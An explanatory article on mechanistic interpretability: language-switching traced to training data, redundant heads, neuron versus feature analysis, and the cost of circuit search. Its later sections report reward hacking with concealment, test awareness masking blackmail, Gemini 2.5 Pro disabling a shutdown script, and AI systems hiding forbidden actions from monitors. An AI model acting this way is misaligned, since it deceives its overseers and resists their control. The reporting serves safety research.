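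The researchers then searched for language names in the descriptions from five conversations, in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish respectively. In each case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before Claude wrote in it. They hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages, so random invention can't explain the pattern. But the verbaliser itself might have guessed the user's language from other information in the activation. And because Claude switched languages in all five conversations, they don't show how often such descriptions appear before an ordinary English reply.

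Because the language appeared so early and on such thin evidence, the researchers suspected a fault in the data for supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example replies. They thought someone might have translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. An English question about repairing a Lada, for example, might have a Russian answer. To predict that answer, the model would have to guess the user's original language from small clues in the English. The researchers later found training data like this.

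| Step in the explanation | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Vodka" was not needed for the switch | Claude still replied in Russian after the change to "champagne" | Tested on one prompt |
| Claude represented the language before writing in it | Descriptions from five conversations | Observed indirectly |
| This representation caused the switch | It appeared before the reply | Inferred |
| The training data contained mismatched pairs | Researchers found them | Observed directly |
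| The pairs taught Claude to switch | They fit the behaviour | Inferred |
| Correcting the pairs stops the switching | The paper reports no such test | Not shown |

Anthropic's summary, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says the data caused the behaviour. The paper itself says more cautiously that the data corroborated the hypothesis. The explanation is probably right, because the researchers predicted an unusual fault in the data before they found it. Still, a large training set might contain some mismatched pairs that have little effect on the model.

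Researchers also need to test whether a representation affects the reply, because when "Spanish" was swapped for "French" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's J-space, the model still wrote Spanish. For Opus 4.6, they could edit "Russian" to "English" in a description, steer the model with the difference between the two versions, and see whether the reply changed language.

They could test whether the mismatched pairs caused the language switching by fine-tuning two copies of the model from the same starting point, one with those pairs and one with corrected pairs. This would take much less computation than repeating all of the training. If the released model no longer switched languages, that would be weaker evidence, because other changes in its later training could also have stopped the switching.

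Researchers can test this kind of tracing on a model whose unusual behaviour they caused. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained on invented documents about biases in the systems that score models' replies. Further training had taught it to exploit these biases and conceal that it did so. Anthropic reports that an automated investigator without access to the training data found the root cause in 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read the autoencoder's descriptions, and in less than 3% when it could not.

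Being able to search the training data helped investigators. When they could search only the pretraining text, which contained the invented documents, they often found the documents almost immediately. When they could also search the post-training data, they did worse because they mostly looked there.

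## Why analyses of the same behaviour can disagree

Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same behaviour if they search different parts of the training data or different components of the model. Two teams may study the same model, make no mistakes and still attribute a translation to different attention heads.

### When either of two heads is enough

Suppose heads A and B each copy the English verb to the end of the prompt, and later neurons produce "dort" if either head supplies "sleeps". The table shows what the model writes when a researcher removes a head or patches in that head's output from a run where the verb was "sleeps".

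| Intervention | Source verb is "sleeps" | Source verb is "eats" |
|---|---|---|
| None | "dort" | another verb |
| Remove A or B | "dort" | another verb |
| Remove both | another verb | another verb |
| Patch A or B from a "sleeps" run | "dort" | "dort" |

Removing one head at a time gives each head a score of 0, although removing both destroys the translation. Patching one head at a time into the "eats" run gives each a score of 1. The Shapley value, which averages a head's effect with and without the other head, gives each a score of 0.5. Three researchers could therefore publish different scores for the same head and each be right about what they measured.

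In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues use a case with the same logic to show that a standard test of circuits can't determine which explanation is right. The test switches off everything outside the proposed circuit and checks whether the output stays the same. Head A alone, head B alone and the two together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small. But someone who thinks that only B matters would expect patching A to do nothing, and the last row of the table shows that the model then writes "dort". Only an explanation that includes both heads fits every row.

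In a large network, nobody knows in advance which heads can stand in for each other. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so testing every pair would take 523,776 ablations per prompt, and some behaviours may have three or more routes. Redundancy can also depend on the input. For example, Qwen3-VL-8B had a second route that kept its answers in Chinese, but it rarely had one that kept them in German.

### Later components can compensate

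In the invented example, head B does the same thing whether or not head A is present. Real models can also change their later processing after an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers removed one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off units during training and might therefore teach a model to cope with missing parts.

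In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes while the models processed ordinary training text. Later components usually restored only part of the head's direct effect. The amount restored varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes the model overcorrected.

Part of this repair comes from the final rescaling, in which the model divides the residual stream by roughly its length. Suppose that, before rescaling, a head contributes 1 to the score for "dort" and everything else contributes 2. If the stream has a length of 5, the rescaled score is 3/5, or 0.6, and the head supplied 0.2 of it. Without the head, the stream might have a length of only 4, which would make the score 2/4, or 0.5. Removing the head would then lower the score by 0.1, half of the 0.2 it supplied. Rushing and Nanda also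 found small sets of neurons that normally cancel some of a head's effect and cancel less when the head is missing. Why models repair themselves is still unclear.

The two simplest measures of a head's importance therefore disagree in this example, with the sum behind the score giving the head 0.2 and ablation giving it 0.1. A small drop after ablation doesn't show that the head did little in the normal run. When Lasnier's and Brinton's teams removed translation heads, the effects were clear despite any compensation, but other heads may have gone unnoticed because the model could replace them.

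### Many explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can meet the usual standards of mechanistic interpretability. They trained networks so small that they could check huge numbers of candidate explanations. One network, with two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, computed exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. A network can compute XOR in several ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

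The researchers tried every possible sub-network and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value had to be consistent with the neuron's activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm's intermediate steps would. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, and 159 ways to map them onto the network.

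Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons per layer, the median number of circuit interpretations was 38. With five, it was 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, perhaps because fewer of its parts were idle. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

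These results may not carry over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so a wrong explanation can easily go undetected. Researchers can test a claim about translation on thousands of sentences, but a language model also has far more parts that rival explanations could use. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

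They also consider whether an explanation that predicts and controls a model's behaviour is good enough, even if others would do as well. It is not enough when the other explanations would lead to different actions. For example, someone who wants to stop the model from writing "dort" and knows only about head A will remove that head and see no change.

### Findings in untrained networks

An analysis can also find a mechanism where there is none. Méloux and colleagues trained probes on BERT, an early language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but never significantly better than probes on 100 copies of the model with random weights. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can probably learn to spot words such as "terrible" without relying on anything the model learned in training.

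Probes for parts of speech beat the random copies only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of places from Pythia-160M's activations. The vectors for the place names already explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates before any layer had processed them. Passing them through layers with random weights reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained layers added geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

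The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on B randomised networks and calculate

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1),

where k is the number of them that score at least as well as the real model. With 20 random networks, none of which matches the real one, p is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can randomise all the weights, only some layers, or the labels that a probe learns to predict. Each version tests a different claim. Keeping the word vectors and randomising everything after them, as in the experiment on places, tests whether the layers add anything.

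A search through many components needs a stricter threshold. Naufil tested 384 heads for language specialisation. At a threshold of 0.05, about 19 would look specialised by chance even if none were. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of heads, which gives 0.00013. The formula needs at least 7,679 random networks to produce a p-value that low.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that beating a random network is still a low bar. A circuit containing only head A would easily do so, even though it leaves out head B. They recommend reporting every explanation that fits the evidence, which here means saying that either head is enough. A good score also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is true. For example, a reconstructor was able to rebuild Qwen's activations from descriptions that were false.

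### Neurons or learned features

Two accurate analyses can also look different because they divide the network into different parts. For several years, much of the field preferred to analyse learned features rather than neurons. Anthropic (2022) observed that neurons in large language models rarely seemed to correspond to one clean feature. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

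For example, two neurons can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

A feature's reading is the sum of the two activations, each multiplied by the corresponding number in the feature's direction. If only *a* is active, the readings for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and discarding negative values leaves the right answer. If *a* and *b* are both active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features are still identified correctly, though more weakly. If all three are active, the vectors cancel out and the information is lost. The arrangement therefore suits features that rarely occur together. Neither neuron stands for a single feature, so labelling the neurons would be misleading.

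*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a network that had to represent 400 features with only 30 neurons. When the features were common, it used one neuron for each of 30 features and mostly failed to represent the rest. As the features became rarer, it packed four into three neurons, and then three into two, as in the example.

If language models do the same, researchers have to find the directions, which is what sparse autoencoders are meant to do. Anthropic (2023) made this case and concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in that study scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in an OpenAI project the same year, only about 1.7% of neurons were judged interpretable.

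Cammarata's October 2026 estimate for Qwen3-32B is very different. Roughly 90% of "poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Cammarata argues that many neurons only look mixed because they grew in small steps during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Poor tools made other neurons look more mixed than they were. A neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool covered only the earlier text and left out the next word, which was often "boat".

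The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Suppose a neuron responds to "kick the bucket" and to the French "casser sa pipe", which also means "die". It has one job if that job is to detect idioms about dying, but two if each language counts separately. Cammarata gives closely related idioms in two languages as an example of this problem, and thinks the reason they share a neuron matters much more than how to count them. In research on multilingual models, though, the count can change the conclusion. One researcher might report a representation shared between English and French, and another a neuron that mixes two things.

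Other recent studies also favour neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, like Kimi K3, uses only a few of its sub-networks, or experts, for each token. When Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts' neurons to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote descriptions of individual neurons, which a judge model used to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. When they removed a neuron and simulated its activity from its description, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They accept that some neurons have unrelated functions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits built from neurons are as sparse as those built with sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were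 enough to control whether a verb agreed with its subject.

In November 2026, Anthropic published two posts by Shone and Dunlap that return to analysing neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for John the evangelist, author of the fourth Gospel. The two seem unrelated if one looks only at what activates the neuron. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) reports that steering models with neurons works about as well as steering with trained methods, but that neurons usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

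Critics object that a network can have readable neurons and still be too complicated to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error within Tigges and colleagues' 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but a larger number (about 286,000 compared with 14,000) because it has so many more in total. Inneratom-ai has not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. Neurons that are easy to describe on ordinary text may behave differently on the unusual prompts that most need explaining.

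Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes the middle position that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* gives this some support. It re-examines a small model that seemed to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, and traces the model's advantage to an unintended mixing of the inputs. The advantage vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

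If Linsefors is right, neurons are the better unit for the layers that contain them, and sparse autoencoders remain a sensible way to read the residual stream, where Brinkmann and colleagues looked for grammatical features. However, *Methodological disaster zone* mentions that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple baselines on the AxBench benchmark. The choice of unit also doesn't remove redundancy, since one perfectly readable neuron can still substitute for another.

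### Checks that make an attribution more credible

Suppose a researcher claims that ten heads carry the verb in English-to-French translation. The first test is whether the claim holds for prompts that weren't used to choose the heads. The features that Tiwari and colleagues selected, for example, flipped far fewer answers on new statements. The new prompts should include both similar and unfamiliar kinds of text. A post by Testingthewaters suggests gibberish, attempts to get around safety rules, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. The post also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

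The researcher should also compare the ten heads with random sets of ten from the same layers. A single random set can't show how often chance would produce an equally large effect. By the formula above, it takes at least 19 random sets to get p down to 0.05. This comparison controls for general damage, but a separate test is needed to see whether the method finds "translation heads" in an untrained network.

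A precise prediction made before the intervention is less likely to come true by accident. Almost any damage to the model could make "dort" less likely, so a drop in its probability is weak evidence. If patching the ten heads with their outputs from a run with "eats" makes the model write "mange", general damage is an unlikely explanation. An explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a test of this kind when swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento". For redundant heads, the prediction should cover combinations, such as that removing either head alone changes nothing but removing both changes the verb.

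Agreement between methods is most informative when the methods have different weaknesses. Exact patching and its gradient estimate can agree and both be incomplete, because neither detects anything the two prompts have in common. The evidence that models answer the Dallas question in two steps is stronger because it comes from different methods. Lindsey and colleagues found the steps in Haiku using learned features, and Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons that perform steps such as getting from a city to its state.

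Disagreement can also suggest a useful experiment. If a head adds a lot to the score for "dort" but removing it changes little, later components may be compensating. To test this, the researcher can remove the head while holding those components at their original activations. If the score now falls by the amount the head added, those components were compensating for its removal.

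## What model size and cost leave unexplained

Checks like these require many runs of a model and access to its activations. Few people have that access for the largest models, and the number of possible tests grows much faster than model size.

### The models studied and the models in use

The table gives examples of large models on which researchers have used each method. Companies rarely publish the sizes of their commercial models.

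| Method | Open or research model | Commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on altered data | 8 billion parameters | – |
| Attribution graphs | Transcoders for up to 27 billion | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Influence functions | 52 billion | – |
| Steering with trait or emotion vectors | 70 billion | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Activation patching | 72 billion | – |
| Natural language autoencoders | 7 billion | Claude Opus 4.6 |

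The open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 39 times as many as the largest model in the middle column. It uses only 104 billion of them on any one token, and the gap is much smaller if only those are counted. But the parameters it uses vary, so a neuron that matters on one prompt may not run on the next.

Kimi K3 is free to download, but its weights, stored at one byte per parameter, would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Researchers would also have to adapt their methods to its unusual design.

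The developers of closed models control who can see the activations, and ordinary users receive only text. Outsiders therefore can't check Anthropic's measurements on Claude, though they can repeat its methods on open models. For the same reason, nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the evidence for legible neurons applies to models with private architectures, according to testingthewaters, who expects that at least some of it does.

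### Findings at several sizes

Some findings hold across a wide range of model sizes. The three signals that link Joe to the map appeared in models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Averaging a word's representations across languages preserved its meaning in both the 7-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 2. This is a reason to expect similar results in larger models, though a new architecture could change them.

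Other results depend on model size. Qwen3-VL handled the content and language of an answer separately with 8 billion parameters but not with 2 billion. Removing accidental translations from the training data harmed a model with 1 billion parameters much more than one with 8 billion. If that trend continues, the largest models depend on such translations less than tests on small models suggest.

Some of the most informative experiments have been run only on small models. The model trained without English had about 178 million parameters, and the test that started from false descriptions used one with 7 billion.

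### How the cost grows

Removing attention heads one at a time can miss redundant heads, which may show an effect only when removed together. The table shows how long it would take to test every combination of a given size on one prompt for the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, assuming 1,000 runs per second.

| Heads removed together | Combinations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 2 | 523,776 | 9 minutes |
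| 3 | 178 million | 2 days |
| 10 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 10 trillion years |

There are far more neurons. The largest Gemma 3 model needs roughly 286,000 of them on each token, and these form 41 billion pairs. Testing all the pairs for a single token would take more than a year at the same speed.

Gradient estimates can score components one at a time with little computation, but they don't test combinations. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues criticised automated searches for circuits for relying on either inefficient algorithms or inaccurate approximations, and proposed treating the search as an optimisation problem. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents another method, whose computation grows with L(L − 1)/2, the number of pairs among L locations in the model. Doubling the number of locations from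 100 to 200 makes this part of the computation about four times as large, a far smaller increase than testing every subset would require.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder to learn a model's features takes about 18 times as much computing time for a model with 9 billion parameters as for one with 2 billion, although the larger model is only 4.5 times the size. Two estimates can't establish a trend, but if computing time kept growing with the square of the size, a model with 100 billion parameters would need about 475,000 hours on one H100. A company with 1,000 of these chips could finish in three weeks, whereas a university group with eight would need almost seven years.

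### Proofs that finding circuits is hard

A clever search might avoid most of these runs, but in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved limits on how much such a search can help. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of layers of neurons without attention heads.

One of their problems is to decide whether, for a given network and input, some set of at most *u* neurons gives the same output on its own as the whole network. They proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed set by running it, but no known method quickly finds one in every network, and none exists unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

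Finding a small circuit remains hard even if the network has few layers or the circuit can have a few more neurons than the smallest one. Finding a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output is also NP-hard. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking one candidate may require searching through all the inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits pass tests on one dataset but fail on other text.

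Adolfi and colleagues also found easier problems. An algorithm can quickly find a circuit that works and contains at least one necessary neuron, though the circuit may also contain many unnecessary ones. They argue that a common automated method, which removes components one at a time whenever the output hardly changes, is well suited to finding such circuits. Researchers can also test a small set of neurons for redundancy by trying every subset, since ten neurons have only 1,024 subsets.

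*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how much the word "minimal" can leave unclear. In its example, a network takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of six parts by XOR. Part 1 outputs x₂, parts 2 and 3 output x₁, parts 4 and 5 output the XOR of x₁ and x₂, and part 6 always outputs 0. Parts 2 and 3 cancel out, as do parts 4 and 5, so the network outputs x₂.

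| Kind of minimal circuit | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular part breaks it | Parts 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | Parts 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | Parts 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | Part 1 |

All four circuits give the right output every time. But someone who found parts 2 and 4 would describe a calculation with x₁ that the network doesn't need, and removing more parts wouldn't reveal the mistake. For a network with 1,024 parts, Hadad and colleagues' algorithms need about ten tests to find a quasi-minimal circuit and up to about a million to find a locally minimal one. The researchers also use software that proves a circuit agrees with the network over a continuous range of inputs. They tried this on image models, where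 tiny changes to the input could break circuits found by ordinary sampling.

Assuming P and NP differ, a proof of NP-hardness means that no fast method works for every network, but it doesn't show that the networks people train are among the hard cases. Programs called SAT solvers often solve large instances of an NP-complete problem in logic, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that researchers can translate the single-input version of the circuit problem into that logic problem. Training might also give networks a structure that makes circuits easier to find. The few heads that stand out in translation are encouraging, although finding influential heads is easier than finding the smallest circuit that works alone. Adolfi and colleagues are less hopeful, because existing search methods give results that vary greatly between tasks and often aren't faithful to the model.

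### When a faithful account is too long

Even an instant search for an explanation might return one too long to understand. A whole network is a perfectly faithful account of itself, but shortening that account usually leaves something out. For example, the rule that French nouns ending in "-tion" are feminine is short and nearly always right, but it is wrong for "bastion". A complete account also needs a list of exceptions, and that list is needed to explain why a model wrote "le bastion".

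In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) suggest that language models in general have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind a model's behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy heuristics that also matter for its performance. They think researchers have succeeded mainly with the legible part.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated how much performance a model loses when a sparse autoencoder's shortened account of a single layer replaces that layer's activations. With one of the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation. Reporting errors on a linear scale, as papers did, made this loss look small. On that scale, a rise in error from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, although the first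 undoes far more training. Larger autoencoders capture concepts that smaller ones miss, but they also give people more features to read about.

Small errors accumulate over a reply. Suppose a short account of a model predicts its next token correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It would predict every token of a 200-token reply correctly only about 13% of the time.

### Two laboratories change direction

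In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team no longer aimed at complete reverse-engineering. They were disappointed with the field's progress, including their own. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and self-repair made interventions hard to interpret. Most techniques also struggled with the behaviour the team now cared about, such as long reasoning and tool use by agents. The team decided to judge its work by its success on concrete safety-related tasks. Earlier that year, the podcast host Robert Wiblin had called the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead" in his introduction to an interview with Nanda.

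Nanda and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0% of the time in tests for misaligned behaviour such as blackmail, but partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers computed a vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The vector might also have contained something that encouraged bad behaviour, though Nanda and colleagues consider this unlikely. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simple probes and steering vectors worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted.

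The DeepMind team could sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working through maths problems and had been warned that it would shut down when it asked for the next one. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

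A year later, Anthropic changed direction, partly because this kind of reading may stop working. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants monitors that read activations directly. It also needs to investigate incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing when it acted, which may not appear in its text.

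DeepMind and Anthropic now both put usefulness ahead of completeness. DeepMind's team recommended examining a model's written reasoning as one of the first things to try, while Anthropic's team is preparing for that reasoning to become less informative.

### The case for full reverse-engineering

Many researchers still work on the older goal. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers work on it. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability.

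One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that demanding a practical purpose in advance steers people away from important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress is incremental. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that research on a model's internals needs extra resources, yet has to compete on the same tasks with less demanding methods that ignore the internals, so the work that survives is whatever scores well, whether or not it produces understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept that ambitious reverse-engineering might succeed with more time, and want it to continue as one bet among several.

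The case has since become stronger, because recent evidence suggests that individual neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers thought, and AI agents can now do much of the work. The blogger tsogt argues in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy* that weaker models can interpret stronger ones, so researchers should automate the process. The idea has also attracted commercial interest. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work there.

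Automation could make it practical to describe every neuron in a large model, but not to test every pair. Suppose a model has 10 million neurons and an agent needs one minute to describe each. A person working at that speed without breaks would need 19 years, but 1,000 agents could finish in a week. Testing every pair of neurons at the same speed would take those agents about 95,000 years. They would have to choose which interactions to examine, as human researchers do, and could miss the same kinds of redundancy.

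Each description an agent writes also has to be tested against the model's behaviour, because an agent can write a plausible but false description as easily as a true one. Agents can run many of these tests. But if the final account fills a million pages, people will have to rely on a summary, which may leave out the exception they need.

### Where partial explanations are enough

Developers can test how well a monitor works without understanding the rest of the model. For example, if a monitor reads one direction in the activations to detect harmful requests, they can measure how many it misses and how often it flags harmless ones.

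Partial explanations can also help researchers find faults, because a hint about where to look is enough. Anthropic's researchers used descriptions from natural language autoencoders to find the training data that probably taught Claude to answer in Russian, even though such descriptions are often wrong in detail.

Good test results can mislead. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly plans to lie. It might score perfectly on a benchmark of such cases but miss a model that deceives people without spelling out its plan.

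Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in a billion replies, a test of a million replies has a 99.9% chance of finding nothing. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to address this at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Researchers would track the structure a model acquires during training and use it to estimate how often the model would fail, even if no test had produced a failure. They would then train the model to lower that estimate. The structure could be far too long for a person to read, since only the estimating program would need to use it. The Center is still trying to develop the estimators the plan depends on, which must work for a wide range of computations.
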